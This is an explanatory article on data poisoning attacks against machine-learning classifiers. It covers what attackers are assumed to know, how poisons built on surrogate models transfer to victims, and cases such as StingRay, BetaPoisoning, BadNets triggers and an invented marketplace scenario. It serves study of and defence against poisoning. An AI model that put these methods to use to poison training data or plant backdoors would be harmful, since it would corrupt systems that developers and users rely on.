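# What Data Poisoning Attackers Know, and How Well Their Attacks Transfer to Unknown Models

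## How poisoning works and where the attacker's knowledge comes in

Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model misbehaves. Such a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Its developer collects a training set, usually a list of examples paired with correct answers, or labels, such as photographs with the names of what they show or emails marked as spam or not spam. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's answers on these examples come close to the labels. The developer then uses the model on new inputs.

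Anyone who can write to the training set therefore has some indirect influence over the parameters. Outsiders can write to many training sets, because developers scrape images from the web or train models on what users type. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning also happens outside laboratories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mentions Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from conversations with its users.

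A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. The victim is the model trained on it, or the party that trains that model. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. A targeted attack changes the output on one chosen input, or a small set of them, without affecting the rest. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage security system to classify one particular suitcase as safe. The system appears to work until that suitcase arrives. An availability attack lowers accuracy in general. For example, early attackers of spam filters sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, and filters trained on it began to reject legitimate mail too. A backdoor attack changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger,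 which is a pattern the attacker chose. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose shirt carries a certain symbol. This kind of attack requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the later input. A developer's ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal availability attacks, but targeted and backdoor attacks can leave the results almost unchanged.

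### The victim does not exist yet

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to fool a finished model by altering its input, without changing the model itself. An attacker with access to the model can try an altered input, look at the answer and try again.

In evasion, the defender commits to a defense and the attacker adapts to it, whereas in poisoning the attacker commits first. The trainer, who may collect the data months later, then chooses how to train. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) stress this asymmetry in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The attacker cannot revise a picture that a trainer has already scraped. If the attacker cannot access the trained model, they may never find out whether the poison worked.

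The attacker makes the poison before the victim model is trained, so they have to predict which clean examples will be used alongside it and which architecture (the arrangement of the model's parts) and settings the trainer will choose. In the basic scenario of Geiping and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting weights, the random grouping of examples into batches, or the random crops and flips that trainers apply to images. Even the trainer doesn't know the results of these random draws before the run.

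Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat evasion and poisoning in one framework and note that poisoning attacks are harder to derive because the model changes as the attacker adjusts the poison. Formally, this is a two-level optimization, with the victim's training nested inside the attacker's search.

There are intermediate cases. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) includes an attacker who adds poison when the trainer updates an existing model, so an earlier version of the victim already exists. A trainer may also fine-tune a checkpoint, which means training a saved and often public set of weights further on new data. The attacker can then study those starting weights. If a developer outsources the whole training job to an untrusted contractor who turns out to be an attacker, the attacker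 does not have to predict anything about the training.

Without such a shortcut, the attacker usually gathers a stand-in, or surrogate, dataset, trains a surrogate model on it, and builds a poison that works on that model. If the poison also works on the victim, it is said to transfer. Cinà and colleagues report that most poisoning attacks on systems the attacker cannot inspect rely on surrogates and transfer.

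### A midpoint classifier

A toy classifier shows how a rehearsal can go wrong. It labels a number A if it is below a threshold and B if it is above. The threshold is midway between the average of the A training examples and the average of the B training examples. Suppose class A has 9 training points with mean 0 and class B has mean 10, so the threshold is 5. The classifier puts an input of 5.5 in B, and the attacker wants it in A.

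The attacker needs only one poison, a point at 12 with the label A. Adding it raises the mean of A from 0 to 12/10 = 1.2 and moves the threshold to (1.2 + 10)/2 = 5.6, so the target at 5.5 now falls on the A side.

But suppose the attacker guessed the size of the dataset wrong, and the victim's class A has 19 points, still with mean 0. The same poison lifts the mean of A only to 12/20 = 0.6, so the threshold stops at 5.3 and the attack fails. The victim uses the learning rule that the attacker expected, but the attack doesn't transfer because the surrogate had only 9 points in class A.

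In general, with *n* clean points in A and one poison at position *p*, the threshold is

5 + *p* / (2(*n* + 1)),

and the attacker captures the target whenever *p* is greater than *n* + 1. An attacker who knows that *n* is 9 can get by with a poison just above 10. The poison at 12 has a little slack and works for up to 10 clean points. An attacker who has no idea of *n*, beyond a feeling that it is probably not much over 20, can put the poison at 25.

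| Poison, labeled A | Threshold with 9 clean A points | Threshold with 19 clean A points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (target in B) | 5 (target in B) |
| One at 12 | 5.6 (target in A) | 5.3 (target in B) |
| One at 25 | 6.25 (target in A) | 5.625 (target in A) |
| Two at 12 | 6.09 (target in A) | 5.57 (target in A) |

The poison at 25 works in both cases, and so do two poisons at 12. An attacker who knows less can make up for it with a larger or cruder poison.

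Moving the poison from 12 to 25 has two drawbacks for the attacker. First, it causes more errors on inputs other than the target. With 9 clean points, the poison at 12 makes the model misclassify every genuine B input between 5 and 5.6, while the poison at 25 does this to every B input between 5 and 6.25, a band about twice as wide. The attacker gains nothing from the extra errors, and they may alert the trainer. Second, the poison at 25 is easier to detect. If the trainer discards any A example more than 15 away from the class mean, this removes the point at 25 but keeps the one at 12.

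A bigger poison helped when the attacker guessed wrong about the amount of data, but it may be useless when the attacker guesses wrong about the learning rule. If the victim uses the median (the middle value) of each class instead of the mean, moving the poison from 12 to 25 has no effect, because in either place it counts as one more point above the middle.

### What a stronger poison costs

Research on real classifiers finds the same trade-off between damage and concealment. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) examined attacks that compute the most damaging points available against linear classifiers. Those points lay so far from the genuine data that an outlier filter could easily remove them. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) similarly notes that an attacker who carelessly maximizes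 damage can produce points that fail against even the simplest countermeasures. Flipping labels takes much less calculation, but in the anomaly-detection experiments the mislabeled points were often harder to detect than the computed ones because they lay closer to genuine points on average.

An attacker can also use more poisoned points, each with a weaker effect. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Keeping each poisoned point close to the clean data weakens its effect, so the attacker needs more of them. They argue that adding points may take little extra effort where the data come from sensors, since many devices from one supplier share the same vulnerability. That seems right for a factory full of identical sensors, but much less so for an attacker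 who has to get each poisoned image past a curator. But detection can undo the whole attack, because the trainer may throw away the entire training set.

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies backdoors in image classifiers. It calls the use of too many poisoned samples over-poisoning, which makes the backdoor harder to remove from the trained model but easier to detect. Attackers who used neither too many nor too few still fared poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the paper's defenses mitigated every attack tested, using a trusted clean sample equal to 1% of the data and losing at most 2% in accuracy. The study tested whether backdoors survive attempts to repair the model, not whether they survive an unfamiliar architecture or dataset. It therefore supports the idea that extra poison makes an attack easier to detect, but it doesn't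 measure how much extra poison would improve transfer.

### Success rates and loose labels

Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. The meaning of that rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. For each trial in their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly chose one of ten pretrained models, a target image, and the images to alter, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. Some of the earlier experiments they reviewed used a single set of starting weights throughout, or a single target image. In backdoor work, a trial can also be one triggered input shown to one trained model. A rate of 80% might therefore mean that one poisoned model in five resists the attack, or that a single model resists it on one triggered input in five.

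An equal poison budget is also not enough to make results comparable. In the midpoint classifier, only the poisoned share of class A matters, so two poisons at 12 among 18 clean points move the threshold to 5.6, the same threshold as one poison among 9. For neural networks, however, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success rate can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, even when the poisoned percentage stays fixed.

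Papers call an attacker white-box if it has full knowledge of the victim, gray-box if it has partial knowledge, and black-box if it has little or none, but they draw the lines in very different places. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the value of every parameter at every step of training, and can adapt the attack during training. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoors, a white-box attacker knows the architecture and the distribution of the data. Geiping and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but they call the setting gray-box. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* uses "white-box" even for partial knowledge, as long as the attacker knows something about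 each of the data, features, algorithm and parameters. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, uses "gray-box" for every case that is neither white-box nor black-box.

Papers also use "black-box" to mean different things. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues cannot query the victim, but knows which features it uses and ideally collects surrogate data from the same distribution as the victim's. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe one who typically queries the model and observes its predictions. Such access is odd for a poisoner, who has nothing to query until training ends unless an earlier version of the model is already in service.

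White-box experiments still have their use. Demontis and colleagues treat the results as upper bounds on the damage, and a developer who is testing a defense has good reason to start from the worst case. Someone who wants to know whether an outsider could carry out the attack needs the facts behind the label. For a reported attack, these are the questions to ask:

1. What exactly did the experimenters let the attacker know about the data, the model and the training?
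2. Does this kind of poison need that knowledge, or would a fixed rule such as flipping labels do?
3. Does the victim start from a checkpoint that the attacker can download?
4. Is there a reason to expect a poison built on this surrogate to work on this victim?
5. Did the experimenters try architectures that were missing from the attacker's surrogates?
6. Did they change the victim's training settings and random draws?
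7. Did the attacker hold the victim's clean data, or only data that resemble it?
8. Did the attacker know the exact input that the victim would later see?
9. How long must the poison keep working, and can the trainer simply wait for a better model?
10. If the victim is a language model, does the attack carry over to other language models and other ways of fine-tuning them?
11. How much of the published success rate is left after the answers to the other ten?

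## Listing what the attacker is assumed to know

A reader can work out what an experiment gave its attacker by following the victim's training from start to finish and noting everything the attacker would need to repeat it. Nine items cover most cases.

The training data are the clean, labeled examples that the model trains on alongside the poison. An attacker may have all of them, some of them, or only similar examples. The features are the numbers that the model receives, and preprocessing turns a raw file into those numbers. It might shrink and crop a photograph, or list the permissions that an Android app requests. A tokenizer cuts text into short pieces called tokens. The surrogate's tokenizer may keep a rare word as one token while the victim's splits it into three, in which case the victim doesn't receive the token that the poison was built around.

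The next item after the architecture is the training recipe, which covers the rule for adjusting the weights, the size of each adjustment, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, any penalty on large weights (regularization), and any random changes to the examples (augmentation). The list also includes the starting weights, which are either random or copied from a checkpoint; the random seed, which fixes chance events such as the order of the examples; and the final weights produced by training. The last two items are the exact input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong (the target input) and whether the attacker can query the victim.

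For each item, the attacker has the real thing, a stand-in, or nothing. Authors often don't say which, and that omission is also worth recording because the experiment's code had to use something.

### A notation for knowledge

Demontis and colleagues shorten the list to four symbols. They write the attacker's knowledge as

κ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimizes, and w the weights after training. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has a surrogate in its place. Their black-box attacker is

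κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

X has no hat because this attacker knows which features the victim uses, despite never querying it. For images, this assumption gives the attacker little extra information, since the features are simply the pixels (although X would also need a hat if the victim cropped its images in a way the attacker didn't know). For a malware detector whose features would otherwise be secret, it gives the attacker a great deal.

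The fourth symbol needs some care in poisoning, because the attacker has to work out w before it exists. For some simple models it follows from the other three symbols. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, for example, has exactly one best solution, so anyone who has D, X and f can compute it for every poison they are considering. A neural network can end up in many different places, and where it ends up depends on its starting weights w₀ and the random seed s as well:

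w = train(D ∪ P, X, f, w₀, s),

where P is the poison. An attacker who knows D, X and f perfectly still doesn't know w.

Cinà and colleagues use a broader list. They count starting weights and training settings as part of the attacker's knowledge of the model, and they add knowledge of the test inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify. They found that some attacks depend on knowing these inputs, although earlier work had not mentioned this explicitly.

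### Features, algorithms, instances and leverage

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker under four headings whose initials spell FAIL:

- **Features:** which features can the attacker read?
- **Algorithms:** how close is the attacker's learning algorithm to the victim's, and does the attacker know the victim's parameters?
- **Instances:** which labeled training examples does the attacker hold?
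- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change?

Features, algorithms and instances correspond roughly to X, f with w, and D. Leverage is control, not knowledge, and the two can come apart. An attacker may be able to read every entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities without being able to edit any of them. Conversely, a malware author may never see the reputation score that a security company assigns to a program, yet still be able to change it indirectly. (Demontis and colleagues deal with control separately, as a set of permitted changes to the data.)

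For each published attack, Suciu and colleagues check under each heading whether the paper states a limit on the attacker and whether it tests the attack under that limit. If the paper states no limit but the attack needs that kind of access, they record an implicit assumption.

They audited nine attacks this way, four of which interfere with training. None of those four had been tested with an attacker who knew only some of the features. The paper on an early attack against support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible) did not mention feature knowledge, although the attack needed every feature. The audit also marks instance knowledge as irrelevant to that attack because the attacker already knows the victim model. That seems too generous for a poisoning attack, since a poison's effect on the retrained model depends on the rest of the data.

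### StingRay with less knowledge

Suciu and colleagues also built a targeted attack, StingRay, and tested it with different things withheld from the attacker. Its poisons are clean-label, meaning that their labels look correct to anyone who inspects them. StingRay starts from an ordinary training example that resembles the target but already has the label the attacker wants, and copies some of the target's features into it. If the target is a malicious Android app, the attacker takes a harmless app and adds a few of the permissions and system calls that the malicious one uses. Each altered app gets only about ten of these features, but together the apps lead the classifier to associate the features with harmless software. The attacker keeps adding poisons until their own surrogate model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

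The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the altered apps must still look harmless. To check whether they do, the researchers generated thousands and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose original still counted as harmless, 89% passed as harmless too.

They attacked four systems, at first with full knowledge:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Average number of poisons |
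|---|---|---|
| Neural network that classifies small photographs | 70% | 16 |
| Drebin, an Android malware detector | 50% | 77 |
| Predictor of which software vulnerabilities will see an exploit | 6% | 7 |
| Predictor of data breaches at organizations | 34% | 18 |

Even an attacker who knew everything about the exploit predictor nearly always failed. That system uses data from Twitter and public vulnerability databases, and the attacker could change only the Twitter data. The breach predictor's 34% combines two scenarios. In one, the attacker has compromised a blacklist of suspicious internet addresses. In the other, they have broken into a few organizations and can damage those organizations' reputations on every blacklist. The attack succeeded 5% of the time in the scenario where the attacker could influence fewer features and 63% of the time in the other.

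The researchers then reduced the attacker's knowledge, but only for attacks on the malware detector and the image classifier. Drebin, the malware detector, is a linear support vector machine with 545,333 features, trained here on 85,148 apps. The table gives success as a share of all 1,717 attacks, first on the attacker's surrogate and then on the victim. The victim figure counts only attacks that also worked on the surrogate, since an attacker would not launch the others.

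| What the attacker had | Worked on the surrogate | Also worked on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| A different training algorithm for a linear model | 42% | 33% |
| The right kind of classifier with default settings | 38% | 35% |
| 10% of the victim's training apps | 69% | 27% |
| 8,514 similar apps, none of them the victim's | 53% | 21% |
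| 43,865 similar apps, none of them the victim's | 36% | 29% |
| Full knowledge, but control of only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Missing features hurt this attack far more than the wrong algorithm did. The attacker who knew 60% of the features expected to succeed three times out of four but succeeded about one time in eight.

A likely reason lies in how a linear classifier works. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that an app has, so the target's score is

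(sum over features the attacker can see) + (sum over features the attacker cannot see).

StingRay lowers the weights in the first sum. This brings the target app's score below the surrogate's threshold, because the surrogate has no second sum. The victim model does have one, and the hidden features in it still raise the app's score.

The same formula explains why limited leverage produced such a different result. The attacker could change only the features that come from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The other features still counted against the target, but this time the surrogate included them. The attacker succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 50% under full control, but could tell in advance which attacks would fail.

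Having too little data also led attackers to overestimate their success. When the attacker had a tenth of the victim's apps, the attack worked 69% of the time on the surrogate but only 27% of the time on the victim. With full knowledge, both rates were 50%. Suciu and colleagues attribute this overestimate to gaps in the attacker's data that the victim's data fill. Dilution probably contributes too, as it did in the midpoint classifier. Successful attacks on the small surrogate used 57 poisons on average, which is about 0.7% of the surrogate's 8,514 apps but less than 0.07% of the victim's 85,148.

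An attack's success rate on the attacker's own surrogate is therefore little guide to its success on the victim unless transfer has also been measured. Of the attacks that seemed to succeed on the surrogate in these experiments, 4% also worked on the victim when the attacker had a fifth of the features, 39% when it had a tenth of the data, and 79% when it used a different training algorithm.

Success rates varied much less for the image classifier. The attack succeeded on 70% of targets with full knowledge and on 62% to 78% under the ten restrictions. Withholding the outer 39% of each image reduced success to 63%, but withholding 66% left it at 71%. Success was 65% when the surrogate had one hidden layer fewer, and 67% when it had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers.

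Suciu and colleagues conclude from these differences, among other things, that an attacker who can alter only part of an image makes more potent poisons than one who can alter all of it. But most of the differences could be chance, because with only 100 targets, a rate of about 70% has a standard error of roughly 4.6 percentage points. They also conclude that keeping the architecture secret gives little protection. However, their surrogates were slightly smaller versions of the victim, so the result isn't evidence about a victim of an entirely different design. The hidden two-thirds of each image was also its border, which is a mild restriction because the object is usually in the middle.

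Even the attacker with full knowledge sometimes mispredicted which attacks on the image classifier would work. The attack succeeded on 78 targets in the attacker's own tests, but eight of those attacks failed on the victim, and four that had failed in the tests would have worked. Suciu and colleagues traced this to the training software, which did not process the examples in the same order each time. In terms of the nine items, the attacker did not know the random seed.

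The image experiment also let the attacker control how many poisons went into each training batch, which none of the FAIL headings covers. The researchers first trained the network on clean images, then updated it with batches of 32 that mixed clean images with poisons. They tried 4, 16 and 32 poisons per batch and kept the number that worked best. An attacker who posts pictures on the web for a developer to collect can't choose which batch they land in. The malware results are closer to an outsider's position because the victim trained from scratch on all the data together.

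### The same label for different attackers

Lists like these are useful partly because papers define the usual labels differently. Consider an attacker who knows the victim's architecture, has no access to its weights, and trains a surrogate on similar data. Cinà and colleagues would call this a black-box transfer attack, their term for attacks in which someone with partial knowledge works through a surrogate. They use "black-box query attack" for attackers who refine their attack by querying the victim. Zhao and colleagues would call the attacker in this example gray-box, since they reserve "black-box" for someone with no direct access to the architecture, parameters or training data.

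Even within one paper, the labels may not separate attackers by the thing that matters. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, study models that learn a series of tasks one after another. Their attack poisons the data for later tasks so that the model forgets an earlier one. They define three attackers:

| Item | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
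| Data from the task to be forgotten | The exact training data | Other data from the same task | Other data from the same task |
| The victim's safeguards against forgetting | No | No | No |

Some victim models record how important each weight was to earlier tasks and protect the important ones, while others use a second model to generate examples that resemble old data. Liu and Ditzler withhold the importance record and the generating model from all three attackers, even the white-box one, so that the attack will work against more kinds of victim. The black-box attacker still has real examples of the task it wants the model to forget.

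In one of their experiments, a model learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits and used generated reminders. Without poison, it scored 87% on the first pair. When 5% of the later training data was poisoned, accuracy fell to 66% with the white-box attacker, 67% with the gray-box attacker and 64% with the black-box attacker. These differences are within experimental error. On a different task with rotated digits, the white-box attacker did somewhat more damage, reducing accuracy from 93% to 83%, while the black-box attacker reduced it to 87%.

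All three attackers in the digit-pair experiment had data from the right task. The experiment doesn't show what happens without such data, so it doesn't establish that the attack needs hardly any knowledge. A small gap between "white-box" and "black-box" results may only mean that the experimenters withheld the information that mattered least.

The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" don't show whether the attacker knows the victim's secret features, and for Drebin that could be the difference between 50% and 3%.

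### A completed knowledge sheet

The sheet below describes an invented case. An online marketplace trains an image classifier to spot prohibited goods in sellers' photographs. It fine-tunes a public checkpoint on 40,000 photographs from a private archive, which its moderators have labeled "allowed" or "prohibited". Every month it repeats the fine-tuning from the same public checkpoint, with recent uploads added to the archive. The attacker is a seller who wants next month's model to allow one particular photograph of a banned knife.

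| Item | What the attacker has | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,000 photographs from live listings, plus pictures of banned goods from other websites, because the marketplace deletes its own | Stand-in |
| Features and preprocessing | The image size and color scaling in the checkpoint's public code, but no information about cropping | Partly real |
| Architecture | The design that the company's engineers named in a blog post | Real |
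| Training recipe | The default settings from the checkpoint's documentation, but no information about whether fine-tuning changes the whole network or only its last layer | Stand-in |
| Starting weights | The checkpoint, except for a new last layer that starts from random weights | Mostly real |
| Random seed | Nothing | Unknown |
| Final weights | The surrogate's, since next month's model doesn't exist yet | Stand-in |
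| Target input | The exact photograph, which the attacker will upload | Real |
| Queries | Allowed-or-prohibited answers from this month's model, none from next month's before training ends | Partly real |
| Control | Every pixel of 50 uploads, but neither their labels nor their place in the training order | Limited |

Cinà and colleagues would probably call this black-box transfer. For Zhao and colleagues it is gray-box, and they give almost the same case as an example, an attacker who has the pretrained model but not the fine-tuning data. It doesn't fit Demontis and colleagues' black-box setting, because this attacker knows the architecture and can query an earlier model. Their notation doesn't fit it well either, because f would need a hat for the recipe but not for the architecture.

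The sheet is most useful when compared with one for a published experiment. Suppose a paper reports 80% success against the same architecture and checkpoint, and the experimenters built the poison with the victim's own 40,000 photographs and retrained only the last layer. That attacker had the real training data and recipe, while the seller has stand-ins for both. Before applying the 80% to the marketplace, a reader would want to see the attack tested with different data and with fine-tuning that updates the whole network.

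## How much knowledge each kind of poison needs

In the marketplace example, how much the seller's stand-ins weaken the attack depends on how the seller makes the poison. To make an optimized poison, an attacker simulates the victim's training or its internal features, which requires some dataset and some model. A heuristic poison follows a fixed rule, such as changing a label or stamping a small pattern onto a picture, which an attacker can do without a model.

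### Poisoning as two nested problems

Demontis and colleagues write an optimized availability attack as one problem inside another. Suppose the attacker adds a single poison with features x and a label chosen in advance. The inner problem is the victim's training, which finds the weights w* that minimize the training loss T on the clean data plus the poison. (A loss is a number that grows as a model's answers get worse.) The outer problem is the attacker's. They hold some clean examples, the validation set, and look for the x that makes the trained model's loss V on those examples as large as possible:

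choose x to maximize V(w*), where w* minimizes T(x, w).

The attacker starts from some x and moves it step by step in the direction that raises V fastest, which is the gradient of V. The difficulty is that x affects V only through w*, the result of an entire training run. By the chain rule,

dV/dx = ∂V/∂x + (dw*/dx)(∂V/∂w).

The hard part is dw*/dx, the shift in the trained weights as the poison moves. At the minimum of the training loss, ∂T/∂w = 0. This stays true as the poison moves and the weights follow it, so the derivative of ∂T/∂w with respect to x must be zero too:

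∂²T/∂x∂w + (dw*/dx)(∂²T/∂w²) = 0.

Solving for dw*/dx and substituting gives

dV/dx = ∂V/∂x − (∂²T/∂x∂w)(∂²T/∂w²)⁻¹(∂V/∂w).

Each term calls for different knowledge:

| Term | Meaning | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| ∂V/∂w | How the validation loss changes with the weights | Clean validation data, a loss function, the trained weights |
| ∂²T/∂w² | How sharply the training loss curves around its minimum | All the clean training data, the victim's loss function with any regularization, the trained weights |
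| ∂²T/∂x∂w | How moving the poison changes its pull on the weights | The poison, the victim's loss function, the trained weights |
| ∂V/∂x | The poison's effect on the validation loss if the weights stay fixed | Usually nothing, since the validation set doesn't contain the poison |

The midpoint classifier gives a small example. The mean m of class A is the value that minimizes

T = (a₁ − m)² + … + (aₙ − m)² + (p − m)²,

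where the a's are the clean points and p is the poison. Here ∂²T/∂m² = 2(n + 1) and ∂²T/∂p∂m = −2, so the mean moves by 1/(n + 1) for every unit that the poison moves. That is a tenth with 9 clean points and a twentieth with 19. A wrong guess about the size of the dataset therefore enters only through the second derivative.

The derivation assumes that training ends exactly at a minimum, which is reasonable for logistic regression but doubtful for a neural network, whose training may stop well before reaching one. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because ∂²T/∂w² has an entry for every pair of weights. According to *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), the time for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The attacker also has to retrain the model each time they change the poison.

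An attacker with only a surrogate model can still compute every term, but the values will be the surrogate's, so the attacker may adjust the poison in a direction that has little effect on the victim model.

### The first case: support vector machines

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out this gradient for the support vector machine. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the victim's training data, and can draw more examples for validation. They say that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could instead use a surrogate set from the same distribution.

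The attack takes an ordinary example of one class, such as a handwritten 7, and gives it the label of the other class, such as 1. It then changes the pixels in small steps along the gradient, retraining the support vector machine after each step, and stops when the validation loss barely rises. By then the bottom of the 7 has straightened and looks more like a 1.

This gradient depends on fine details of the clean data. Most training points have no influence on a support vector machine's boundary, and the matrix the attacker inverts includes only the points exactly on the margin. The formula also assumes that no point joins or leaves this group during a step. A surrogate sample with the same overall distribution will usually have different points on the margin, so the attacker's calculation will be similar but not identical.

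Biggio and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 images for each of three pairs of digits and added one poison. Before optimization, when the poison was just a mislabeled digit, the classifier's error was 2–5%. After optimization, it was 15–20%. This is an unusually direct comparison of a heuristic poison with an optimized one, because the label, budget and starting image are the same. However, these figures come from individual example runs. Results varied a good deal in repeated runs with more poisons, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small datasets.

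### Flipped labels and "The Hammer and the Nut"

The mislabeled digit at the start of that attack is the simplest heuristic poison. To make one, an attacker needs an example and some control over its label. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. Doing this requires no knowledge of how the search engine works.

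Random flips can do far less damage than the best-chosen ones, though. According to the survey, finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and researchers use approximations. An attacker who chooses flips by their effect on the trained model also needs a model to calculate that effect, which makes the attack less simple than flipping labels at random.

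*The Hammer and the Nut* asks whether an attacker can do better than random flips against a linear classifier and still avoid the two-level problem (the hammer of the title). Its method, BetaPoisoning, puts mislabeled points where the class under attack is densest. It estimates the density at a point x from surrogate examples xᵢ of that class:

density at x = average of exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / h),

where h is the average distance between pairs of examples. The attacker looks for an x with high density and gives it the other class's label. To save more time, BetaPoisoning builds each poison as a weighted mixture of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts only the mixing weights. For the handwritten digits 15 weights were enough, in place of 784 pixels, and for the color photographs of CIFAR-10 30 weights replaced 3,072 pixel values.

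BetaPoisoning runs an optimization but never trains or simulates the victim, so it counts as a heuristic here. The attacker doesn't need the training set or the victim's parameters. The method exploits the fact that linear classifiers must separate two classes with a single straight boundary. If points labeled 0 sit in the middle of the 4s, no such boundary can classify every point correctly. A random label flip may hit a point at the sparse edge of a class, where it does less harm.

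Cinà and colleagues attacked support vector machines and logistic regression on two pairs of digits and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They compared BetaPoisoning with random flips and with two-level attacks that knew the training data, and averaged over five runs. They report that BetaPoisoning did about as much damage to the digit classifiers as the two-level attacks, and more when the victim had weak regularization. The CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this. These are the average times for making a full set of poisons against victims with the stronger of two regularization settings:

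| Data and victim | Number of poisons | Two-level attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 0, support vector machine | 100 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Digits 4 and 0, logistic regression | 100 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Frogs and ships, support vector machine | 75 | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Frogs and ships, logistic regression | 75 | 16,851 seconds | 9 seconds |

In the last row the two-level attack took over four and a half hours.

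The conditions in these experiments were favorable to an attacker without the training data. The surrogate images came from the same dataset as the victim's and outnumbered them, with 1,000 digits against 400 and 500 photographs against 300. In the timed runs, the poisons also made up 20% of the training set, a budget few outsiders would have. The results do answer the narrower question in the paper's title. Against a linear classifier, an attacker with good surrogate data and a large budget gains little from simulating the training.

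Neural networks are a different matter, and Cinà and colleagues leave nonlinear classifiers to later work. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, sort availability attacks by what the attacker knows. Some have the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. Others lack only the test data, and a last group has the training data and nothing else. Label flipping belongs to the last group, and Lu and colleagues find such attacks weak and often unsuccessful against deep networks. (An attacker who sends in mislabeled examples of their own doesn't need even the training data, only examples of the right kind.)

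Lu and colleagues' own attack assumes the attacker knows everything except the test data. It trains a second network to produce poisons, alternating between improving that network and training the victim, and uses second derivatives to anticipate how the victim will respond. It can make tens of thousands of poisons at once, while many earlier methods made them one at a time. They report that it is much more effective than earlier attacks and at least ten times as fast. However, the attacker again has to know or guess the model and how it will be trained.

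### Stamped triggers

Simple rules have worked better for backdoors than for other kinds of poison. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images, stamped a trigger on each copy and changed its label. With handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. For all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the trained network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

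They also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector then misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it.

The rule itself requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest contractor who trains the model for the customer and so knows a lot about it. This attacker held the training set and, in some of the digit experiments, had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. In the traffic experiment, the attacker used the training data's annotations to locate each sign and decide how large to make the trigger. The high success rates therefore come from a well-informed attacker, even though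 the rule is simple.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who lacks most of that knowledge. The attacker wants a face recognition system to mistake them for someone else, but doesn't know the model's architecture, weights or training set. The data consisted of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, which Chen and colleagues divided into separate sets for training, making poisons and testing.

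In the simplest version, the attacker takes one photograph of a face, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels all five with the name of the person they want to impersonate. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Other versions use a trigger that makes the model identify any face as the chosen person, such as a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly into the image or a pair of glasses pasted over the eyes.

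Chen and colleagues tried the same rules on two victim models. They trained DeepID, a face recognition network, from scratch. For VGG-Face, a network already trained on other faces, they retrained only the last layer.

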